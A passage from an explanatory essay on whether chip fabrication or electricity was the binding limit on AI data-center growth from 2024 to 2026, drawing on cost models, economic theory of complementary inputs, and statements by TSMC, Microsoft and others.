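# Chip fabrication versus electricity as the binding limit on AI computing

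## What does it take to add AI computing capacity?

AI computing capacity is the stock of specialized processors that companies have installed and powered in data centers to train AI models and run them for users. Adding capacity requires both new chips and new power. A handful of companies make the chips, mostly in East Asia, while electricity comes from power plants and grids in every country, under local rules and at local prices. Since 2024, people in the industry have disagreed about whether chips or electricity is holding growth back.

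The power capacity of large projects is measured in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that a one-gigawatt site draws enough electricity for about a million American homes. The largest AI data centers had reached about that size by late 2026. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Epoch ranks the New Carlisle campus of Amazon and the AI company Anthropic first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computers, followed by SpaceX's Colossus 2 with 946 MW and OpenAI's Abilene site with 824 MW. Epoch estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment, and expects about 80% of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values.

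### From wafer to running server

Adding a gigawatt of capacity starts in a fab, a factory that builds circuits on thin discs of silicon called wafers. The work takes thousands of steps, and the finest layers of the most advanced processors require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. One gigawatt requires tens of thousands of these leading-edge wafers. Memory makers produce memory chips in other fabs and stack them into blocks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory on one base. People usually call the finished package an AI chip or a GPU (graphics processing unit, after its original use).

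Server makers then mount the packages on boards with ordinary processors, storage and network links. Nvidia sells much of its output as whole racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall that hold 72 GPUs each. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) writes in *Financing the AI Buildout* that one current rack draws roughly 142 kilowatts, whereas racks in older data centers often drew 5 to 10. Removing so much heat from so small a space requires liquid cooling. In the usual arrangement, which Ostrovsky (2026) describes in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, coolant runs through metal plates in the racks and passes its heat to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors.

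Van Nieuwerburgh works through the example of a 200 MW campus. At the same ratios, a site that receives one gigawatt has about 833 MW for computing equipment, enough for about 5,900 racks, or a little over 420,000 GPUs.

The racks go into a powered shell, a finished building with electricity and cooling in place. At this size, the shell needs its own substations and high-voltage lines. Its power comes from the public grid, once the utility has granted a connection, or from on-site generation, usually fueled by natural gas. Even with power, the chips may not run immediately. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a March 2026 podcast interview, the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel said that some cloud companies take six months to get GPUs working, while others take far less time. He said that around 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell chips need attention after installation.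 Some only need to be unplugged and plugged back in, but others have to be returned to the manufacturer.

Few companies operate at each step. Nvidia designs most AI processors, and Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the rest. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all the leading-edge ones outside China. It prints them with EUV tools made only by ASML, in the Netherlands. Patel put ASML's output at about 70 machines a year, at $300 million to $400 million each. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate memory. GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi build the large gas turbines for the most efficient power plants, and utilities run the grids and decide who may connect. The big cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, are Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They buy chips and buildings on a scale that few others can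 match and rent much of the computing capacity to AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025 their combined capital spending exceeded $400 billion, more than four times the 2020 total of roughly $97 billion. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections above $800 billion for 2026.

### What a gigawatt measures

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which electricity is used. Energy is the total used over a period, and for whole industries it is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh). A constant load of one gigawatt would use 8.76 TWh in a year. Real data centers use less per gigawatt of capacity because their machines don't always run at full power. Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm Gartner of 132 GW and 565 TWh for all data centers, AI and otherwise, in 2026. A constant load of 132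 GW would use 1,156 TWh in a year, so the forecast implies average use of about half the capacity. Grid planners have to provide for peak demand, so arguments about whether there is enough power for AI are mostly about gigawatts.

A capacity figure in gigawatts can refer to IT power or total site power, and confusing the two can produce errors of a third or more. IT power is what the servers and their network equipment draw. Total site power adds cooling, lighting and the losses from converting high-voltage current into the low voltages that chips use. Engineers call the ratio of total site power to IT power "power usage effectiveness". In its ranking, Epoch assumes a ratio of about 1.2 at peak load for operators such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others.

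Epoch AI has also estimated how much of a site's power reaches the GPUs, using Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 racks. The complete servers draw 1.53 watts for every watt the GPUs draw. Switches and management machines outside the servers multiply that by 1.14, and cooling and losses multiply it again by 1.4. The whole site therefore draws 2.44 watts for each watt the GPUs draw, so the GPUs get about 40% of its power. At a one-gigawatt site, roughly 410 MW would go to the GPUs, 215 MW to the rest of the servers, 90 MW to other computing equipment, and 285 MW to cooling and losses.

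A data center needs more generating capacity than its servers draw. Patel starts with IT power and adds 20 to 30% to estimate what the whole site needs. He also says that turbines do not run at their full rating, and that PJM, a large American grid operator, plans for about 20% spare capacity with its turbines at around 90% of that rating. If these allowances compound, a gigawatt of servers needs roughly 1.6 or 1.7 GW of generating capacity.

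AI computing capacity can be measured by the electricity it uses. Processors from different designers vary in speed and price, but all of them need power, so a developer can plan a site before anyone has chosen the chips. The site also outlasts the chips. In a second interview, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028* (August 2026), Patel said that power plants last thirty years and data center buildings fifteen to twenty. Common cost models write off a GPU in about five years. Customers also rent capacity by the megawatt, at around $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year.

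The drawback is that the amount of computing per gigawatt varies. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power at a single AI site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Together, these rates imply that computing per watt at the record-holding sites grows about 40% a year. When the quantity of computing matters, analysts often convert capacity into H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024.

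### The stock, and what 2026 adds to it

At the end of 2025, the world had enough AI chips to draw about 30 GW, including cooling and losses. That is close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. To estimate this, Epoch AI took the number of chips the five largest designers had sold, multiplied it by each chip's maximum rated power, and then multiplied by 2.5 to account for everything around the chip. The result is an estimate of what all the chips could draw at once rather than a metered total.

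Nor were all of those chips running. The documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that its counts cover delivered chips, which may still be waiting for installation. A separate estimate by Epoch AI has about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and 16 million in operation. The gap comes from an assumption, that a chip starts work one quarter after its sale, and the true delay could be longer or shorter. Taken at face value, it would leave about a fifth of the world's AI computing in crates, on loading docks or in halls that were not yet live. (The share of the watts would be somewhat smaller, since the newest chips do more with each one.)

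Capacity is growing very fast from this base. In March 2026 Patel expected roughly 20 GW of new capacity in the United States during the year. In August he gave worldwide figures of 30 GW added in 2026, 50 GW in 2027 and about 70 GW in 2028, with about 70% of current additions in the United States. That share implies about 21 GW of US additions in 2026, which is consistent with his March estimate.

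Patel's figures agree less well with Epoch's total. If his 30 GW is IT power, as his March numbers were, the sites would need 36 to 39 GW, more than everything installed before that year. Yet in August Patel said that the 2026 additions would not double the watts deployed, and he accepted a world total of more than 200 GW by the end of 2028. Subtracting three years of additions from that total leaves around 50 GW at the end of 2025, compared with Epoch's 30 GW. Scope may explain part of the difference, because Epoch counts only dedicated AI chips from five designers and Patel does not define his starting stock. Comparisons of supply with demand therefore carry an uncertainty of about 20 GW in the installed base. The yearly additions matter more for determining what limits AI computing, and they are large on either count.

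### What a gigawatt costs

In March, Patel gave a round figure of $50 billion per gigawatt. Other estimates range from $30 billion to $80 billion, largely because they use different definitions from those above. In late 2025, Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The same data centers cost closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power, because some of that power goes to cooling and losses rather than servers. Van Nieuwerburgh's September 2026 estimate of $41 billion is also per gigawatt of site power. That is about $49 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which appears to match Patel's figure.

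The match is partly a coincidence. In August, Patel explained that the $40 billion to $50 billion people quote covers only the servers, networking and optical links, not the building or the power plant. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, equipment alone would cost about $34 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Differences in chip generation probably explain some of the remaining gap. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the brokerage Bernstein estimated $35 billion and Nvidia $50 billion to $60 billion, and that Bernstein's analysts suggested Nvidia was looking ahead to later, more expensive racks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since given a higher range of $60 billion to $80 billion, quoted in The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*.

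The split of costs is less disputed than the total. For his 200 MW campus, Van Nieuwerburgh allots $5.6 billion to computing equipment, $2.2 billion to the building and its systems, and $0.4 billion, or 5% of the total, to additional power infrastructure. Electricity is also a small share of yearly costs. Epoch AI models a grid-powered data center with one gigawatt of IT power and estimates that it costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The model assumes 71% utilization and a 14% overhead for cooling and losses, so the data center uses 7.1 TWh a year. At the assumed price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $590 million, or 7% of the yearly total.

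The owner of an AI data center could pay twice the going rate for electricity with little effect on the total cost, but the electricity can still be hard to get. A project planned for 2027 cannot go ahead on time if the utility cannot connect it until 2029 or if a memory chip it needs is sold out, however small a share of the budget the connection or chip is.

Delay is expensive whether the chips or the power is missing. At the rents Patel reports, an idle gigawatt loses roughly $27 million to $41 million a day in revenue. Companies therefore try to have both arrive together, but they order them years apart from suppliers who plan separately. A new fab takes two to three years to build, by Patel's account, while Amazon has put up data centers in as little as eight months. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a full gigawatt.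 Some delivered GPUs sit unused until a data hall opens, while Google, according to Patel, has had data centers it could not fill with its own processors because TSMC had no more capacity to make them.

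## What does it mean for one input to be the binding limit?

A GPU without electricity does no computing, and neither does a powered data hall without GPUs. Economists call inputs that are useful only together complements. The simplest model of complements assumes fixed proportions, as in a recipe, so that the input in shorter supply sets the output:

computing = min(chip capacity, power capacity)

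Both capacities are in gigawatts of IT power. Chip capacity is what all the delivered servers would draw if they were running. Power capacity is what finished, connected buildings could supply to them.

The binding limit on AI computing is the input whose increase alone would raise output. Suppose the world has enough AI chips to use 20 GW of power, and enough power capacity to supply 25 GW. All the chips can run, and 5 GW of power capacity stands idle. Chips are the binding limit here because another gigawatt of chips would add a gigawatt of computing, whereas another gigawatt of power would only add to the idle capacity.

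The shadow price of an input is the extra value from one more unit of it. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) assumes that a gigawatt of recent Nvidia servers rents for about $12 billion a year, or $3 per GPU-hour. At that rent, ignoring running costs, the shadow price of chips in the example is $12 billion per gigawatt per year, and the shadow price of power is zero. Owners of empty powered buildings must compete for the few available chips, so they can't charge much more than their own costs, and all the scarcity value goes to whoever has chips.

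If there are instead chips for 25 GW and power for 20 GW, power is the binding limit. 5 GW of chips sit in warehouses, and the next gigawatt of power is worth $12 billion a year. Another gigawatt of chips is worth nothing until there is power to run it. If the two capacities are exactly equal, adding only chips or only power gains nothing. A company then needs more of both, and bargaining decides how the suppliers split the $12 billion.

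Each capacity is also limited by its scarcest component. Chip capacity depends on processors, memory and packaging, and power capacity depends on generation, a grid connection and a powered shell. Power can therefore be the bottleneck even in a country with plenty of power plants. *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centers but struggles to get it to them.

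### When one input can partly replace another

In practice, the ratio of chips to power is not quite fixed. An operator short of power can run its chips slower. A chip's power draw falls faster than its speed, so the same supply can run more chips and do more computing in total. An operator short of chips but not of power can keep old, inefficient ones running.

Economists describe this flexibility with a constant-elasticity function. With equal weights on the two inputs, it is:

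computing = [½ × chips^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × power^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can stand in for the other. As σ approaches zero, the function turns into the minimum formula above. At σ = 0.5, it simplifies to 2 × chips × power ÷ (chips + power). The table applies the function to the example of enough chips for 20 GW and enough power for 25 GW, measuring computing in gigawatts of standard servers.

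| Elasticity (σ) | Computing (GW) | Gain from 1 GW more chips | Gain from 1 GW more power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 20.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 21.3 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 0.60 | 0.39 |

If chips and power can substitute for each other even slightly, both have a positive shadow price, and "binding" becomes a matter of degree. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.1, an extra gigawatt of chips is worth more than ten times as much as an extra gigawatt of power, so calling chips the bottleneck is nearly accurate. At 0.5, the ratio is only about 1.6, and a company might reasonably invest in whichever is cheaper.

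Economy-wide estimates suggest that inputs are usually complements. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) estimates elasticities of substitution for 174 American industries and finds a mean of 0.49, with 86% of industries below one. About 14% of the estimates are zero or negative, so the individual figures are probably noisy. Baqaee and Farhi (2017), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, cite several studies that put the elasticity well below one over a few years, and sometimes close to zero. None of these figures is specific to AI data centers. For an existing site, the elasticity is probably near the low end, because the operator can do little besides slow the chips down.

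Companies can also increase power capacity itself by using expensive power in place of cheap power. According to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, one developer that could not get enough conventional turbines placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of on-site generation in part of 2026 alone, according to SemiAnalysis (2026), the research firm that Patel runs. The more of this equipment companies can buy, the less a slow grid limits them.

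### Why the bottleneck moves

Investment goes to the scarce input, but new capacity takes time to build. In the first example, chip suppliers profit from the shortage and have a reason to expand, while developers have little reason to add power because 5 GW is already idle. Suppose a few years later there are chips for 45 GW but power for only 35 GW. Power is now the binding limit, so developers rush to order turbines and transformers. By the time these arrive, chips may be short again.

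Something like this has already happened. In the March interview, Patel and his interviewer described the bottleneck moving from advanced packaging to power and then back to chips. Patel thinks suppliers relieved the packaging and power shortages first because packaging and power are simpler to expand. AI chip output had also grown partly by taking production capacity from phones and PCs. That source of capacity was running out by 2026, when Nvidia had become the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix.

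High profits do not always bring quick investment, because suppliers remember earlier busts. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) describes two busts in gas turbines. General Electric shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001, shortly before orders collapsed. Sales then recovered, but General Electric and Siemens both had years below 10 GW between 2017 and 2022. GE Vernova, General Electric's successor, has promised to reach 24 GW a year, which would only return it to roughly its level before the second bust. Patel says chip suppliers are cautious for the same reason, and few of them expect demand anywhere near the 200 GW a year he thinks possible around 2030.

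Buyers try to prevent these mismatches by ordering early. According to Patel, much of Google's $180 billion in capital spending for 2026 is for later years, including data center construction for 2027 and turbine deposits for 2028 and 2029. But the two industries plan at different speeds. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* contrasts the pace of product development in the digital economy with the pace of infrastructure and regulation in power systems. A claim about the binding limit therefore needs a date. Chips could be the limit in one year and power two years later, in which case companies would have to order more of both today.

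### How to tell which limit is binding

High rents for computing show that running servers are scarce, but not whether the shortage is of chips or power. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report prices of up to $50 billion per gigawatt a year for large blocks of capacity available within months, about four times their ordinary rate. Buyers at that price are paying for chips and power already combined, so identifying which one is short requires other evidence.

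Idle stock is the most direct evidence of which input is the binding limit. Chips in storage suggest a shortage of power or buildings, as at Microsoft in late 2025, and empty data halls with power suggest a shortage of chips, as at Google. This evidence is imperfect because, as these two cases show, different companies can be short of different things at the same time. Some idle stock is also normal, because new servers take time to install and repair.

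Queues are easier to count but less reliable. Pandey and colleagues estimate that developers had asked American utilities and grid operators for roughly a terawatt of new load by late 2025. That is about the size of the whole US grid, so most of the requested load can't reflect real demand. A developer can file the same project with several utilities, and in mid-2024 the utility AEP Ohio had 35 GW of requests, 68% of them from developers who did not control the land. In *The AI infrastructure paradox*, Forss (2026) argues more generally that announced demand is a poor guide to durable investment. The chip queue probably overstates demand less, because buyers there often sign orders they can't cancel. According to Patel, when Google asked TSMC for more wafers, it learned that it could get perhaps 5 to 10% more for 2026.

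Scarcity should also show up as profit, because a supplier of the binding input can raise its price. Patel expected memory makers to double or triple their prices again. But he also says that TSMC was not raising prices, and that even ASML, despite its monopoly, has never raised its price by more than the tool improved. When a supplier holds its price down, it has to ration, and the profit goes to customers such as Nvidia that secured an allocation early. A company with few competitors can also earn high margins without a physical shortage, so high profits are not proof of one. On the power side, regulators set many electricity rates according to cost, so a shortage may lengthen the queue for connections without raising the price much.

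The price of old equipment is a better test of which input is scarce. If power is the binding limit and new chips are easy to get, owners should replace old GPUs with new ones that do several times as much with the same electricity, and old chips should lose value quickly. If new chips are the scarce input, old ones should keep earning money. H100 rents rose in early 2026, but the rent on an installed H100 also pays for the powered space around it, so this is weaker evidence than the resale price of the bare chip would be. Stronger evidence is that customers were signing new two- or three-year leases on old chips in data halls that could have housed new ones.

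Prepayments are stronger evidence than queue positions because the buyer loses money if it is wrong. They mostly indicate which inputs buyers expect to be scarce in the future. In 2026 there was evidence for both chips and electricity. Patel put Nvidia's long-term supply contracts at $90 billion, while Pandey and colleagues reported that turbine makers were taking orders into 2028 and 2029 and selling nonrefundable reservations beyond that. Patel also suggested that an investor could offer ASML a billion dollars for the right to buy ten EUV tools two years later, then resell that right once others noticed the shortage, though he doubted that ASML would agree.

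### Why growth rates do not settle it

A common but flawed way to identify the binding limit is to pick the input that is growing most slowly. A teaching calculator from a Stanford course does this. Its default settings have chip production growing 45% a year, network speed 35%, memory bandwidth 28% and energy capacity 15%, so its result is energy. The page describes the calculator as a toy and says the inputs are not really independent.

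Comparing the growth rates ignores starting levels. If there were enough power for 100 GW of chips but only 20 GW of chips, chips would remain the binding limit for almost seven years at those rates. The units also do not match. The calculator measures chip production in operations per second, and computing per watt at the record-holding sites has been growing about 40% a year. If all new chips improved at that rate, 45% more computing would need only about 4% more power. The 45% is also low, since Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. With the same efficiency gain, the power those new chips need would grow nearly 80% a year, a much more serious problem for the grid.

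Even that does not prove that a slow-growing grid is the limit, because AI can take a larger share of it. AI uses only a few percent of American electricity, according to Epoch AI, less than the 12% that goes to air conditioning. Patel expects data centers of all kinds to grow from 3 or 4% of US grid power to 10% by 2028. Their use could roughly triple this way without any growth in the total supply, if the grid had enough spare capacity or other users cut back. But their share can't keep growing like this for long, because five doublings from 3% would take almost the whole supply.

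### How much of the cost is electricity?

With cooling and losses, a site with one gigawatt of IT power draws about 1.25 GW. Running constantly, it would use about 11 TWh a year, which would cost about $0.66 billion at an assumed price of $60 per megawatt-hour. According to the March interview, the same gigawatt rents for $10 billion to $13 billion a year, so electricity would cost 5 to 7% of the revenue. At typical utilization, the share would be somewhat smaller.

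Crooked Timber's *AI Electricity use* (2026) assumes a much larger share for a rough calculation, with electricity making up 25% of OpenAI's cost of serving customers at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At that price, electricity for the gigawatt above would cost $1.1 billion a year, or about 9% of a $12 billion rent. The price would have to be about 27 cents for electricity to reach 25%.

Expensive power is therefore unlikely to stop the buildout. Patel estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the hourly cost of an H100 only from $1.40 to $1.50. In Epoch AI's cost model, everything except electricity costs about $7.9 billion a year per gigawatt, which leaves about $4.1 billion of a $12 billion rent to cover electricity. The owner could pay roughly $370 per megawatt-hour, six times the assumed price, before losing money. Getting power quickly matters far more than its price,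 because the owner loses a day's rent for each day of delay.

Power can be the binding limit even though it is a small share of cost. Baqaee and Farhi illustrate this by comparing electricity production with Walmart, each with sales of about 4% of American GDP. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, holds that a small change in an industry's productivity affects total output in proportion to the industry's sales. By that rule, equal shocks to the two would do equal damage. Baqaee and Farhi show that the rule fails for large shocks when inputs are complements, and that losing much of the electricity supply would be far worse than a similar loss at Walmart. Accounting for this effect raised their estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% to 0.61% of world output.

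The same applies to a data center. If electricity is 5% of the cost, the simple rule implies that losing a tenth of the power would reduce computing by about half a percent. Under fixed proportions, with power already the binding limit, the same loss would reduce computing by 10%. Chip production also has inputs that are essential but make up a small share of the cost. By Patel's count, making a gigawatt of chips a year takes about $1.2 billion worth of EUV tools, while the gigawatt itself costs about $50 billion. The tools also last for many years.

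The cost share shows only whether a company can afford power that is for sale. The $60 price is for energy delivered to a customer who already has a connection. At a site that can get neither a connection nor generators, the shadow price of power may be billions of dollars per gigawatt a year, even if the posted electricity rate doesn't change.

### When neither chips nor power is the limit

The minimum formula can include other terms, such as money. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* models financing, hardware and electric power as three possible constraints on generative AI in the United States. Liu (2026), in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles*, reports that research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 named funding, power, construction speed and immature technology as obstacles. At $50 billion per gigawatt, Patel's forecast of 50 GW of new capacity in 2027 implies about $2.5 trillion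 in spending, although companies would spread the payments over several years. The total is about four times the $600 billion that his firm forecast in early 2026 for that year's capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

Capital can also be the binding limit for one company while others have plenty. According to Patel, suppliers refused for about four months to sign deals with OpenAI because they doubted it could pay, then changed their minds after it raised the money. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimate that SpaceX's plans for 2027 would cost $300 billion to $500 billion, and expect it to need financing from Nvidia. Construction labor could also be the limit. About 5,000 people worked on the 1.2 GW site in Abilene, and at that ratio, building 100 GW at once would take more than 400,000. Patel calls labor a very big constraint, but expects factory-built modules to reduce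 the number of workers needed on site.

Demand is the limit when customers want less computing than the installed chips and power can supply. More chips or power would then add no value, so both shadow prices would be zero. Demand was not the limit in 2026. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn more than $100 billion a year from a gigawatt that rents for $12 billion. They simulated servers selling their output at public prices, and real fleets probably earn much less. In March, Patel matched $60 billion of new annual revenue at Anthropic with about 4 GW of additional capacity, or $15 billion per gigawatt. Even $15 billion exceeds the rent, so Anthropic had reason to want more capacity than it could get.

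## Did power overtake chips as the bottleneck between 2024 and 2026?

Power overtook chips as the bottleneck for some of the largest American cloud companies from late 2024 until roughly the end of 2025. The evidence from 2026 mostly points to chips as the limit, although several forecasters expect power to take over around 2028. Almost everyone who has made a claim either way had an interest in the answer. Cloud executives, for example, have to explain slow growth to investors and want their suppliers to build more.

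### Four shortages with one name

People in the industry use "power" to mean at least four things. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, usually means generation, the total output of power plants. *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026), from the Taiwanese research firm TrendForce, reports that most US power markets have enough generation for approved data centers but have trouble transmitting the electricity to them over the grid. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has complained about a lack of finished buildings. Sometimes the word refers only to a delay, when chips arrive a few months before the hall that will house them.

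Each of these problems leaves chips idle, but for very different periods. A late building may open within months, whereas TrendForce reports that a newly proposed data center can wait more than five years for a grid connection. A national shortage of generation could last longer still. If an executive reports a shortage of "power" because a contractor is running late, that is not evidence that the country is running out of electricity.

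### 2024: the biggest buyer runs short first

In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the GPU shortage was easing and predicted that companies would run into energy constraints while they still had reason to spend more. Nobody had yet built a one-gigawatt training site, and Zuckerberg was worried about how long it would take to get permits for the power plants and lines. Meta wanted to build such sites, so it stood to gain from faster permits.

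Nadella was the first head of a large cloud company to describe power as a current limit. In December 2024 he said on the BG2 podcast that Microsoft was short of power and "not chip-supply constrained" (Confino, 2024, *Microsoft is the biggest of the mystery whales buying up Nvidia chips*). He was speaking partly to investors, and wanted to explain why he was optimistic about the first half of 2025 after Microsoft had been short of capacity in 2024.

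Microsoft was likely to reach this limit before others because it bought more chips. Confino cites an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, in 2024, compared with about 224,000 for Meta, 196,000 for Amazon and 169,000 for Google. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for everything around the chip. On those figures, Microsoft's purchases that year needed about 850 MW of site power, excluding other suppliers' chips.

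Most other buyers were still waiting for chips. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had described demand for its next-generation Blackwell chips as "insane" that October. At the end of 2024, power was the limit at Microsoft, but chips were probably still the limit for the whole industry.

### 2025: chips without buildings

More executives blamed power in 2025, though rarely power alone. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told investors in January that the company was short of power and space. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, blamed both slow chip deliveries and power in February. In July he called power the single biggest constraint, and in October he added that the bottleneck might move to chips at some point. Hood and Jassy were explaining to investors why cloud revenue was not growing faster, which gave them a reason to emphasize limited capacity over weak demand.

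Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2025 that the abundance of AI would eventually depend on the abundance of energy. OpenAI has since called on the federal government to build 100 GW of generation a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. OpenAI would benefit from such a program without paying for most of it. When explaining an immediate shortage in February 2025, Altman said that OpenAI was staggering the release of its GPT-4.5 model because it was out of GPUs. That could have meant too few chips or too few places to run them.

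The best-known statement came that autumn, when Nadella and Altman appeared together on the BG2 podcast. The host asked whether they agreed with Huang that there would be no glut of computing for two or three years. Nadella answered that his biggest problem was power, then described the problem as "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power". He said Microsoft might have chips in inventory that it could not plug in, adding, "I don't have warm shells to plug into."

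Nadella was complaining about how quickly Microsoft could complete warm shells, also called powered shells, near a supply of power. His remark describes a shortage of buildings and a problem of timing, though many people have since cited it as proof that America is short of electricity. He did not say how many chips were idle. Hood had recently told investors that she had expected supply to catch up with demand by then, but it had not. She now expected the shortage to last until at least the middle of 2026.

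TSMC was also short of capacity at the time. VectorShift's summary of the company's October 2025 earnings call lists both wafer production and advanced packaging as very tight. This is compatible with Nadella's account, because a wafer that TSMC starts in October becomes part of a working server many months later, so customers order for the data centers they expect to have open the following year. Microsoft could have too few buildings for the chips it already owned and still want more chips for 2026.

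The case that power was the limit is stronger for 2025 than for 2024 or 2026, but it still depends on a few companies' statements about themselves. Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between chips sold and chips in operation can't confirm those statements, because it is based on an assumed delay between sale and operation.

### 2026: silicon again

In January 2026 an analyst asked C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, whether he considered data centers' power supply when planning new capacity. Wei first said that he worried about having enough electricity in Taiwan for his own expansion, according to the transcript, TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He then said that he had asked the cloud companies that buy from TSMC's customers about power for data centers. They told him that they had started planning their power supply five or six years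 earlier and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", and they asked him to ignore everything else until he had fixed it.

Within about three months, Microsoft's chief executive said publicly that his problem was power, while cloud companies told TSMC that theirs was silicon. Wei did not name those companies, so Microsoft may not have been among them. A company that wants more wafers also has an obvious reason to tell TSMC that nothing else is limiting it.

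Wei had a strong reason to be skeptical, because TSMC was about to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in a year and he said that doing so carelessly would be a disaster. He had looked into the supply of turbines, nuclear plants, racks and cooling systems, and his verdict was "so far, so good". TSMC also benefits when investors believe that its product is the scarce one. But it stood to lose money if the chips ended up in warehouses, so Wei's judgment is more useful than a cloud company's explanation of a slow quarter.

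In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, published by SemiAnalysis in March, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) wrote that packaging and data center power had each been a constraint in earlier years, but that "we are now firmly in the silicon shortage phase". They argued that the large cloud companies would spend even more if they could get the chips. The main AI processors were all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer process in 2026, and AI would take just under 60% of that process's output that year and 86% in 2027. TSMC had run out of clean factory space for more machines, and they expected it to fall short of demand for two years. Memory was also scarce, while packaging was easing.

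SemiAnalysis sells industry data, including the models of processors, fabs and memory behind these numbers, and a shortage makes such data more valuable. Chiam and colleagues claim that chips were scarcer than power, but they also list data centers and power among the major constraints.

By June, Wei saw bottlenecks in power, chip capacity, equipment and upstream suppliers, as Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC says AI demand is straining the entire supply chain*. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," Wei told reporters, as quoted by Wang (2026) in *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*. The investor Reid Hoffman considered a lack of electrical transformers the main bottleneck for American AI, with delivery dates as late as 2029, according to techsoda in *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

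By October TSMC had sent its own teams to examine construction progress and power supply at American data centers, Wei said, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会* (an account of the earnings call). He said the feedback was good and the cloud companies were well prepared. Park (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* ("no sign at all of slowing chip demand"), adds that TSMC considered its customers' finances as well as their power, and still found more demand than it could supply. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) quotes Wei as saying that demand was "still far above our capability today to supply". By then the company's budget for the year was $60 billion to $64 billion.

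This is the best single piece of evidence for 2026 because TSMC tried to exclude orders for chips that customers would lack the power or money to use, and the remaining orders still exceeded what it could make. We could not tell this from the order book alone, since customers can order more chips than they will be able to run. But TSMC has published only its conclusion, not its teams' findings. It also had reason to be reassuring, because chip stocks across Asia were falling the day it spoke.

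Some evidence counts against it. ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США* (2026), a Russian article about the same inspections, cites a June report that builders had started on only half of the US data centers due to open in 2026. Even Amazon's fastest sites take eight months to build, so most of the other half could not have opened on time. But lists of planned data centers have always included many that nobody builds, and the half under construction may still be enough for all the chips TSMC can make. On balance, chips look like the tighter limit for the industry as a whole in 2026, although some companies and regions were still short of power.

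### The rent on an old chip

Rental prices provide evidence that doesn't rely on companies' accounts of their own business. Chiam and colleagues report that in early 2026 on-demand GPU rental prices were rising even for Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. They had also asked every smaller GPU cloud company they knew for a small cluster and found them all fully booked.

This fits a shortage of new chips better than a shortage of power, because a power shortage would have pushed owners to replace their H100s with more efficient models.

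But the rent also pays for the powered space around the chip, and owners can't always replace old chips with new ones. Many H100s sit in halls built for air cooling and much lighter racks, which could not take a 142-kilowatt rack without a costly refit. Some old chips may therefore have stayed in use because their buildings couldn't house newer hardware. The rise in rents is good evidence against a glut of computing and moderate evidence for a shortage of chips.

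### Musk's chips that nobody could switch on

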